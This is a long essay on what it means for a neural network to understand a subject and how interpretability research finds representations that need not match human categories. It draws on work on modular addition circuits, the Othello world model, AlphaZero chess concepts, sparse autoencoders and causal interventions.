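Philosophers have proposed several versions of the ability standard. The first of the five considered here comes from Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016), which lists six abilities involved in understanding why something is so. Someone who understands can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when told the conclusion. They can also do each of these last two in a similar but not identical case. For example, someone who understands why 55 + 71 gives 13 modulo 113 can say that the total went past 113, and can work out what 56 + 71 gives.

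Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013) defines understanding by what people can do with a representation rather than by what they can say. In his view, you understand a thing if you have a mental representation of it that you could modify in small ways to make useful inferences about it or act on it effectively. What counts as useful depends on the context. If the modulus changes from 113 to 114, someone with the rule changes one digit, while someone with the table has to correct 6,328 entries and add 227.

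In 2019 Wilkenfeld proposed a rival account of understanding as compression. He compared himself with students who had memorised a logic proof of twenty or thirty steps. A student who forgets one step is lost, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild the proof from a few rules.

Tamir and Shech (2023), in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, draw three factors from this literature and apply them to neural networks. The first is reliable and robust performance, meaning success on further cases of the same task and on related new tasks. The second is relevance, which requires the representation to keep the information the task needs and drop the rest. The third is good structure, so that small disturbances do little harm. They compare a driver who memorises directions for every trip with one who learns the map. When a road is blocked, only the driver who knows the map can easily find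 another way. Tamir and Shech treat the factors as evidence of understanding without claiming that they define it.

Relevance can also be measured in bits. A pair of inputs in modular addition carries 13.6 bits of information and the answer only 6.8, so a layer that keeps just the answer has everything the task needs in half as many bits. But the first number can't be recovered from that layer. A representation ideal for one task may therefore be useless for another, and a system with many tasks should keep information that looks irrelevant when only one task is considered. In such a system, low relevance on a single task is weak evidence against understanding.

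Freeborn sets four conditions for what he calls systematic understanding:

- The system contains an internal model that is adequate for some purpose.
- The model tracks the property in question without memorising it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the subject.
- The system itself can use the model to derive answers that are at least roughly right.

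For a network, the bridge principles include the conventions that turn a problem into input numbers and turn output numbers into an answer. Freeborn counts these conventions as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. Otherwise, an outsider could supply the understanding by choosing a clever way to read the output. He calls the account deliberately thin, and it requires neither consciousness nor language.

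Beckmann and Queloz match three tiers of understanding to the upper levels of their hierarchy of mechanisms. Conceptual understanding corresponds to features, state-of-the-world understanding to the facts that link them, and principled understanding to compact mechanisms. Training fixes some of the facts, such as which sport a player is known for, and the system updates others as it runs, such as where the pieces stand in a game. Their example of principled understanding is a network that learned to do modular addition by, in effect, rotating points around a circle. They call this understanding "crystallized" because the mechanism is fixed once training ends. This leaves open whether a system can find a new principle when it meets a new kind of problem.

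### A table, a ball-catcher and a strange network

Three awkward cases show where these accounts differ: the full table of sums modulo 113, a person who catches balls well but can't say how, and a network that adds correctly using dimensions nobody recognises. The last two columns apply some of the accounts to cases their authors don't discuss.

| Account | Lookup table | Ball-catcher | Strange network |
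|---|---|---|---|
| Six abilities | Fails, since it gives no reasons | Fails on explaining, succeeds with new throws | Fails on explaining unless it can also talk |
| Manipulability | Fails, since a small change means rewriting half the entries | Passes by adjusting to faster and slower throws | Passes if small internal changes give useful results |
| Three factors | Performs well but lacks structure | Performs well, with the inner structure unknown | Researchers can measure all three |
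| Four conditions | Fails, since it memorises | Passes without needing words | Passes if it derives its answers from the model |
| Three tiers | Falls below the lowest tier | Passes if one mechanism covers many throws | Reaches the top tier if one mechanism covers all sums |

The lookup table fails on every account, but less firmly on Hills's. It fails her list because it lacks certain outputs, which a bigger table could supply, as Block's machine does. Hills could reasonably reply that a person who understands has to draw the conclusions herself, but that adds a condition on how the outputs arise. The other accounts either have such a condition already or, like Tamir and Shech's, rely on evidence that it is met.

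Freeborn describes a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations, and a chess grandmaster who recognises patterns she can't fully put into words. He thinks most human understanding is tacit in this way. He also says the physicist's brain must store some model of how balls move, but this is open to doubt. Psychologists have suggested that fielders just run so that the ball keeps moving steadily across their view, which doesn't require predicting where it will land. Someone who relied on this trick would catch new throws, but couldn't use it to point to where the ball would land if they stood still. We can't tell from the catches alone whether the person has a model or a trick, so a tester would have to ask for that prediction.

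The strange network can meet the requirements of most of these accounts without anyone recognising its dimensions, though some of their wording favours people. Wilkenfeld writes of a *mental* representation, and Beckmann and Queloz describe features as functionally analogous to human concepts. Neither phrase is much of a problem if we read it as describing the role a state plays. Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features will match no human concept, and they call for ideas of understanding that don't depend on the details of human understanding. Hills's second ability and Freeborn's view of what a good representation looks like pose harder problems.

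### Does explaining in your own words require human language?

Requiring Hills's second ability, taken literally, rules out any system that doesn't use language, however well it handles its subject. It would also rule out many people. If Freeborn is right about tacit skill, the requirement would deny most of us credit for most of what we understand, and so would set the same inflated standard that Buckner found in the dispute over chimpanzees.

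Hills can fairly answer that she is writing about understanding why, where giving reasons is much of the point. We expect a doctor who understands why a patient collapsed to be able to tell us. But the words may matter only for what they show. Asking for an explanation in your own words is a way to catch someone who repeats a textbook, because it tests whether you can put the same content into a new form. A system without language can do something similar. We can tell a system that adds modulo 113 that the answer is 13 and one of the numbers is 55, and see whether it supplies 71. We can also ask it to indicate which change to the input would alter the result. Both requests test whether it can work back from a conclusion to what the conclusion depends on, as Hills's last two abilities require.

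A fluent explanation can also make a system seem to understand more than it does. Block's machine would give excellent explanations, and a language model trained on millions of human explanations can produce a good one whether or not it solved the problem that way. A verbal explanation is therefore useful evidence when a system has few ways to produce one without understanding, and weaker evidence when the system was trained on similar explanations, so it shouldn't be required of every system.

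### Whose variables are the natural ones?

Freeborn thinks neural networks often understand, but in a defective way. One defect he names is symbolic misalignment. He means that the quantities a network computes with usually don't match the "natural variables" of its subject, or variables that people can easily read. These are separate complaints, but if "natural" only means familiar to people, the first also applies the likeness standard.

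Freeborn's own examples point to a better meaning. He trained two versions of a system on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first version fitted the planet's position in the sky directly to the date. It captured real patterns, such as when Mars seems to move backwards, but gave no way to read off the orbit's shape. The second had to describe Mars as moving on an ellipse around the Sun. It estimated the eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096, against a modern value of about 0.093. Its estimate of the orbital period was also very close. Freeborn concedes that this version had much of Kepler's insight built in.

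An object's orbit is a better variable than its position in the sky, even though position is more familiar to someone looking up at night, because a few numbers about the orbit generate all the positions. A variable can therefore be natural in the sense that it makes the regularities short to state and keeps them stable when conditions change, which has little to do with what people find familiar. In another of Freeborn's cases, a network trained on the board game Othello tracked each disc as "mine" or "theirs", while the researchers had first looked for black and white. Freeborn grants that the network's choice suited the task better, so the misalignment was on the researchers' side.

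This meaning still depends partly on human choices, because the length of a description depends on which operations are built into the language. The circular method of addition has a shorter description than ours in a language with built-in rotations, but a longer one in a language with ordinary arithmetic. But changing the language changes the length by only a fixed amount, which can't make a table as short as a rule once the problem is large enough.

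Beckmann and Queloz face a similar difficulty when they count it in the Othello network's favour that people can understand its record of the board. Their own evidence offers a better reason. Researchers could read each square with a very simple probe, which suggests that later parts of the network could also read it easily. The researchers' ease of reading matters only as a clue to the network's own ease of use, which bears on understanding.

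Misalignment is therefore a defect when it hinders the system, for example when the odd variables lead to longer descriptions or to failures in new conditions. Freeborn's account is compatible with this view. He says a network needn't represent its subject in the subject's usual mathematical form, and he treats misalignment as falling short of an ideal of scientific understanding, not as failing his four conditions. He values symbols partly because other investigators can inspect and improve them. That is an advantage for a community of scientists, but a network that lacks it might understand its subject just as well.

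### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Misalignment is one part of what Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often track real regularities but rarely organise them under a few general principles. He describes four other symptoms:

- A network may cover its subject with a patchwork of separate mappings.
- Its behaviour may change abruptly when a small, irrelevant change moves an input from one patch to another.
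- It may rely on patterns that exist only in the training data.
- It may mix different factors together, so that nobody can separate and reuse them.

Freeborn gives the explanation in a companion paper, *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, arguing that patchworks are plentiful because a large network can fit the same data in many ways. Networks can even fit random labels perfectly. Training also tends to reach patchworks early, because it makes small adjustments that each improve the fit. A patchwork then tends to last, because once the answers are right, the training objective does almost nothing to reorganise the network.

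Unity therefore needs further pressure. In modular addition this came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. Weight decay worked because the subject has a simple rule for the network to find. Freeborn suggests more tentatively that the way the numbers were fed in also helped. He reports that without weight decay the network goes on memorising indefinitely. This may be too strong, since Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks can go from memorising to generalising without an explicit penalty. The pressure may therefore have other sources.

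The hypothesis predicts that a system will do well on hard problems and then fail on closely related easy ones. If a system uses one rule for all sums, success on a thousand of them is good evidence that it can do the rest. But if it relies on a patchwork of mechanisms, success on problems handled by one is little evidence about problems handled by another, so a high average score can hide large gaps. Judging how far the system's understanding extends therefore requires finding out how much of the subject each mechanism covers.

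The evidence is suggestive but limited. Freeborn's detailed cases are small networks on tidy problems, and several of them ended in fairly unified understanding. For large models he relies on other people's findings, such as a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. The hypothesis is also hard to refute because it concerns only what networks *often* do. The claim about conditions is easier to test. If researchers strengthen the pressure towards simplicity on a subject that has a simple rule, unity should become more common, and if it doesn't, that would count against the explanation.

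Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't separate machines from people. Freeborn says that much human understanding is probably piecemeal too.

### Five questions for a tester

The accounts overlap enough to be useful to a tester. The five questions below apply to one subject at a time, and their answers are matters of degree.

1. Does the system use the representation? A state can carry information that plays no part in the answers. Freeborn trained a network on points around a doughnut-shaped surface and found that the surface it learned had exactly one hole, although nothing in the training mentioned holes. But a separate procedure counted the hole, and he treats that procedure as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network contains the fact without using it, and by his own fourth condition it doesn't understand that the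 surface has a hole.

2. Does it reach new cases? The cases have to be ones that neither stored answers nor some partial regularity could cover. The clerk who knew only that order doesn't matter got 60% of the unseen sums right, so a score well above chance doesn't show that a system has the whole rule.

3. Does it support what-if answers? The system should be able to work out what would follow if some part of the situation were different, and what would have to change to produce a different result. A fielder who has only a trick for catching will struggle here, and so will a network that has learned which things occur together but not which depend on which.

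4. Can the system reuse or change it? Moving from modulo 113 to modulo 114 should take a small adjustment and not a fresh start. For a network whose weights are fixed, one measure is how much further training a related task requires, which is how Tamir and Shech propose to judge robustness. Altering one entry of a table affects one answer, but altering one part of a general mechanism should shift many answers in a predictable way.

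5. Is it consistent across tasks? A system may have a good representation and still not rely on it every time. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models with a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms that respond to the content can drown it out, so the models accept a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one claiming that apples are institutions. A tester who tried only the sensible version would overestimate how far the models can be trusted to follow the logic.

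## Finding representations without assuming human categories

Testers have to find a representation before they can test whether a system uses it. Researchers usually start with a human category, which is sensible because those are the only categories we already know how to label. For example, if they suspect that a chess program tracks king safety, they train a probe to predict king safety from the program's internal activity. But if they search only for human categories, a network that divides up its subject differently will seem to have no representation of it.

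When the first probe fails, researchers need to keep searching. They can work out what the failure might mean, then try other descriptions of the same subject. They can also look for patterns in the network's activity that suggest a description nobody had thought of, and name the representation only once they know how it behaves.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe can fail because the network doesn't have the information. It can also fail because the information is in a layer the researchers didn't examine, because they had too few examples to fit the probe, or because the layer they examined has the information in a form the probe can't detect.

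Most probes are linear, meaning they predict a property from a weighted sum of the network's activity. Suppose one number in a network is +1 when two voters agree and −1 when they disagree, and another is +1 if the first voter voted yes and −1 if she voted no. Multiplying the two numbers gives the second voter's vote, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. But no weighted sum of them does, so a linear probe for that vote would do no better than guessing.

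A more flexible, nonlinear probe could learn to multiply, but its success is harder to interpret because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions, the probe may have computed the property itself. A powerful enough probe could work out a chess position from a bare list of moves, and we would learn nothing about the network that supplied the list. Simple probes can therefore miss representations that exist, but powerful ones can falsely detect them. Researchers partly guard against false detections by running the same probe on an untrained network with random weights.

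### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have worked out a network's method in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. It soon memorised its training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also solved nearly all the other sums correctly.

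Nanda and colleagues looked at how the network's activity changed from one number to the next, and found that it rose and fell in regular waves. Using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies, they found that the network relied on only five of the 56 frequencies possible for this modulus. Someone who knew only the usual method might instead have probed for a state that records whether the total has passed 112.

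The waves make sense if the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a has the coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). The network then combines the coordinates of the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the point reached by turning through both angles, one after the other. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The right answer gets the highest possible score because its angle is a whole number of turns.

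The same method works for 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, with 12 in place of 113. If k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90° and lands on 3. The scores near the right answer are:

| Candidate | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
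| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With k = 1 alone, 3 scores only 0.13 higher than 2 and 4, so a small error inside the network could change the answer to one of them. With k = 5, consecutive hours are 150° apart, which puts 2 and 4 far from 3. When the network adds the two scores, 1 and 5 have the next-highest totals, and 3 is ahead of them by 1. The candidates not in the table all total 0 or less.

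The extra frequencies matter much more when the modulus is 113. With a single frequency, the right answer scores about 0.0015 higher than the next best. With equal weight on the five frequencies this network used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the right answer scores 5 and the next best about 2.6. Nanda and colleagues found that the network performed worse when they removed any one of the five from its output, but slightly better when they removed everything else.

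The network adds 55 and 71 by working out five sets of cosines, which no person would do, but its steps are still intelligible. People add hours by going around a clock face, and mathematicians have known the trigonometric identities for centuries. An unfamiliar method can therefore be made of familiar parts, and researchers who recognise nothing at first may only need to analyse the system with different mathematics.

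The particular frequencies seem to depend partly on luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage that training amplifies.

### Two methods that use the same circle

Finding a circle doesn't reveal how a network uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and usually found the numbers arranged in circles. Some networks added angles as described above, a method the researchers call the Clock. Others used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

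A network that uses the Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers it is adding. On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies just inside the rim, towards half past seven. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies exactly opposite, towards half past one. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

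This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, which lies on every line. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some come close, and the network uses several circles to handle them, with the numbers spaced differently on each. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

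The researchers also used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. A network using the Pizza method should be less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, while the distance shouldn't affect the confidence of one using the Clock method. In the network just described, it did. When the researchers isolated each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%.

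Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned. The Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs, which is easier if the network has attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. The Pizza needs only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza "less intuitive, but comprehensible", and also found networks with more complicated methods that didn't use circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm lies behind this variety. If that is right, the Clock and the Pizza may differ only in how they carry out the same algorithm, like two ways of setting out long division.

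### How language models add

These networks learned only modular addition. Language models also have to represent numbers for many other purposes, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in them too. They studied three models with six to eight billion weights each, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 98% right, and the other two got about 80% and 77%.

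In all three models, the numbers lay along a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of 10 represents the last digit, and the circle of 2 separates odd and even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock method. They included the circle of 100 partly because people count in tens, so a human category guided even this search.

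The helix is probably only part of how these models represent numbers. On three of five other tasks, including dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, it captured less of what the model used than a purely statistical summary of the same activity did. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may rely on additional structure.

Researchers can also be misled by a striking shape in a model's representations. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. When they copied the relevant internal state from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The circle for the answer month became readable only several layers after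 the addition.

The same 28 neurons helped the model add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The intermediate sum also explains some of its mistakes. On questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model often reached the correct total of 30 but failed to turn it into a month. Researchers who scored only the answers would have thought it couldn't do the addition. The more familiar explanation was correct in this case, since many people would also add 6 and 8 and then subtract 12.

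Language models also show something like the school method when they add several longer numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that the models' internal states cluster by the next digit of the answer, and that each cluster divides further by the carry from the column to the right. Together with the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found, this suggests that language models use a mixture of methods. Some of the findings may describe how a model stores numbers and others how it combines them, but researchers have yet to fit them into one account.

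### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves written as sequences of squares. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they trained another version without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

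They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, only a modest improvement on the 26.7% or more for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues inferred that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form. Nonlinear probes still got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so they couldn't compute the board themselves from whatever traces of the moves that network preserved.

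In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

| Probe | Lowest error in Li and colleagues | Lowest error in Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white | 1.7% | 1.3% |
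| Linear, mine or yours | Not tried | 0.4% |

A linear probe fails to recover a disc's colour for the same reason as in the example of the two voters. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player to move, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply ownership by whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The 25% error fits this explanation. A probe that identified empty squares correctly but did no better than chance on colour would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or about 25% of all squares, since on average about half are occupied.

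Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the original finding with a bird that overhears a game of Othello and calls out legal moves. Nearby, the players find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches their board. To work like this network, the bird would have to replace every seed with the other kind after each move. Someone who expected one kind to stand for black would find the grid correct on one turn and reversed on the next, and might conclude that the seeds meant nothing.

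This description suits the game because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, so the same rules cover both players. Some of the network's attention components also hinted at this description, since they attended only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. When Nanda and colleagues altered the internal state in the "mine" or "yours" direction, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

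Human players also think in terms of their own discs and their opponent's, so people can recognise this representation. Researchers had looked for a different human category from the one the network used, and with a linear probe alone, they could easily have concluded that it didn't represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar board features in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

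The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole position. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. A researcher who stopped after finding the board representation would miss any such methods.

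### Chess ideas without names

The work on Othello and addition ended with descriptions that people already had. AlphaZero offers a better chance of finding something new, because it became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nanda and colleagues mention a 2021 study that nonetheless found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero early in its training. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version in PNAS, April 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

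AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. Researchers could therefore look for directions in its internal activity that separated the continuations it preferred from those it rejected, without starting from a list of chess terms. Such a direction captures something relevant to AlphaZero's choices, even if nobody can say what it is.

Many of these directions might be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a direction, and kept the direction only if this version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games by strong human players, and kept directions that AlphaZero's games captured better than the human games did.

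Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles built around the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received examples without any name or verbal explanation of the idea behind them. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%.

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24% to about 46%. This suggests that people can learn some machine concepts they have no words for. However, the percentages are consistent with three players seeing twelve puzzles per stage and the fourth seeing sixteen, in which case the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The players may also have learned something more general, such as AlphaZero's practice of giving up material for long-term advantages. A fairer test would compare them with players who had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated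 positions.

The filter for teachable concepts limits the conclusion further because it removed directions that another network couldn't learn from examples, and these may well include the strangest ones. So the study provides some evidence that machine concepts can be new and still be ones people can learn, but it doesn't show how common such concepts are among everything AlphaZero represents.

The results also make it harder to say which representations are human-recognisable. A grandmaster who has learned to find AlphaZero's moves may be able to use the concept behind them but not explain it, and Freiesleben's definition of a human concept requires both abilities. If the grandmaster later used well-chosen positions to teach the concept to a student, it would arguably become a human concept, although nothing inside AlphaZero would have changed.

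### What is an unnamed dimension about?

A direction that affects a system's behaviour could still be about something even if researchers can't name it, according to the approach the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They start from externalism, the view that what a state means depends partly on its connections with the world. Philosophers developed externalist theories with people in mind, and Cappelen and Dever argue that we should remove whatever is specific to people before applying the theories to machines.

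In later work, they consider the possibility of alien content, meaning that a machine's states might represent things that no human thought represents. They suggest that the facts that give those states their content might be unfamiliar too. This usefully corrects the assumption that every state must match one of our words. But if both the content and the facts that determine it can be alien, someone could claim that any state of any system means something we can't grasp, and nobody could show otherwise.

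The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), ties the content of an internal state to the relation that the system exploits when it succeeds at its task. A state may correlate with many things in the world, but this requirement excludes most of them as its content, because those correlations play no part in the system's success.

The machine from the opening section combines forty light readings into a nameless score for melons. Its score might rise with ripeness and also be higher for melons in green crates, because the shop puts its best melons there. If the machine still picks good melons from red crates, the link with crate colour doesn't explain its success, and we have no reason to think the score is about crates.

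The score might follow a mixture of sugar, water and firmness that usually goes along with what shoppers call ripeness, rather than ripeness itself. Researchers could look for melons in which the two differ and see which better explains the machine's successful choices. If the mixture does, the score represents the mixture. Shoppers had no word for it, but the researchers could still describe it, so people can understand a representation that matches none of their existing categories.

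This won't always produce a single answer. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the internal state that triggers the snap represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. Biologists can predict a frog's behaviour without settling that argument. So machines aren't the only systems with internal states whose content is hard to determine.

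It can also be unclear what success means for a machine. An Othello network trained to make legal moves has an obvious task, but a chatbot learns first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. The same internal state might represent what a typical writer would say if we take the task to be prediction, or the facts if we take it to be answering truthfully. Researchers therefore have to state which kind of success they are explaining before they can say what the state represents.

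### Does every dimension have one readable meaning?

Researchers who want to find many dimensions at once often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. People or other language models then read the texts that activate a given direction most strongly and try to label it. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way.

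There is good evidence that many directions have clear labels, but it doesn't show that the rest do. Some researchers who work on these methods have therefore criticised the assumption that every direction has one meaning people can read. Successful labels can encourage this assumption, which combines the claim that networks store information as directions with the separate claim that each direction has a simple human description.

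Some states make sense only as parts of a procedure. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter to track how many repetitions it has done. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the counter was at seven might find nothing in common among them, although a programmer could explain the counter in a sentence.

One direction in the addition network, for example, gives the cosine of the total at frequency 42. We can describe this value exactly, but by itself it doesn't correspond to any ordinary idea about numbers, and it barely separates the right answer from its closest rival. It becomes useful only in combination with the other frequencies. It is also only part of a feature, because the network needs both a sine and a cosine to locate a point on the circle. The circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B also takes up at least two dimensions, so a method that assigns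 one meaning to each direction would split it.

A list of labels can hide how a network works even when every label is clear. A network could represent playing cards with 17 directions, four for the suits and thirteen for the ranks. A large enough sparse autoencoder might instead produce 52 directions, one for each card. Each would have a perfect label, but the list wouldn't show that the network represents suit and rank separately. An even larger autoencoder could have one direction for every text in the training data, and its labels would then be little more than an index of those texts.

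Some of what a system does may not correspond to any single state. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program designer who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although no part of the program contained that rule. The preference came from many other calculations. A search for a "queen out early" direction might therefore find nothing, even though the program represents the board and uses that representation to choose its moves.

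Labelled directions are still a good way to explore a network, and some labels let researchers predict what will happen when they alter the network. But if researchers dismiss the directions people can't label as noise or as faults in the method, they will find only human-recognisable representations, and the network will seem to have no others. They will have applied the likeness standard before judging the network's understanding. A better reason to discard a direction is that changing it has no systematic effect on what the network does.

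### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that researchers invent new words when existing ones don't fit. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat the difference as a communication problem. People need words for machine concepts they want to learn, and words that convey human concepts precisely to machines.

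One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent this word and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the word can only rely on distinctions the model can already respond to. Researchers used one new word to control the length of the model's answers and another to make its answers more varied.

Both examples began with ideas people already had, so they mainly show that people can use new words to communicate with a model. They provide less evidence that a new word can teach people an unfamiliar concept. The AlphaZero study comes closer to that, although it used examples instead of words. Chess players could combine words and examples by naming one of AlphaZero's concepts, collecting positions that fit it, and arguing about borderline cases, as they do with "initiative" or "compensation".

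Naming a direction "flurg", to borrow Richardson's word, makes it easier to refer to but does not explain it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a good new word should be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey precise information. To meet that standard, researchers have to know when the direction becomes active and what it does. "Frequency 42" is a good name because it comes with a formula.

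Language models might help by describing their own representations. In another paper from 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and a colleague asked models what their newly learned words meant. They tested each description by substituting it for the new word and checking whether it had the same effect on the model. This is a better test than asking whether the description sounds plausible.

Even when a model offers words, they may not mean much to people. Hewitt and colleagues found what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to a concept but that produce similar behaviour in the model.

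## Testing what the representation lets the system do

Researchers can test a representation that has no name in the same ways as one with a familiar label. They can change it and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly, give the system cases that its training didn't cover, or teach it something new that the representation ought to make easier to learn. Any of these tests can give a misleading result, even when the system passes.

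### Changing a state and watching the behaviour

Anthropic's 2024 Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that amplifying one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could make the model bring up the bridge in its answers. It was weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the researchers had amplified the feature far beyond its usual range.

An intervention gives stronger evidence when researchers set the state to a value it takes on another ordinary input and predict a specific result. Feucht and colleagues copied a state from a question about months into an ordinary sum and could predict the answer, which a random disturbance would rarely have produced.

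Researchers can also remove a state. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, borrow a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, which requires that damage to one part of a system impair one function and spare another, and that damage to a second part do the reverse. They trained small networks on eleven tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task required the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another to report which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

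In one type of network, removing individual neurons produced no double dissociation between these two tasks, and the researchers' index of separation was 0.00. When they searched for directions to remove instead, the index rose to 0.37 if the directions had to be at right angles and to 0.47 if they didn't. The network had kept the two tasks partly separate, although few of its neurons specialised in either, and removing only neurons would not have revealed this.

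If an intervention has no effect, the researchers may simply have changed the wrong thing. The system may also have a second copy of the information and carry on as before when they alter the first.

### How an intervention can work for the wrong reason

Success can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a change along some direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, even though the model doesn't normally handle the feature that way. The change works by activating a "dormant parallel pathway".

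A tiny network that outputs whatever temperature it receives is enough to show the problem. It has three internal numbers, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first copies the temperature but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third copies the temperature and passes it to the output.

Suppose the temperature is 3 and researchers want the network to act as if it were 7. They have noticed that the first two numbers always add up to the temperature, so they take this sum to be the network's representation of temperature. To raise the sum from 3 to 7, they add 2 to each of the two numbers.

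| Change | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Raise the sum of the first two to 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Copy only the first from a run at 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy only the second from a run at 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy only the third from a run at 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

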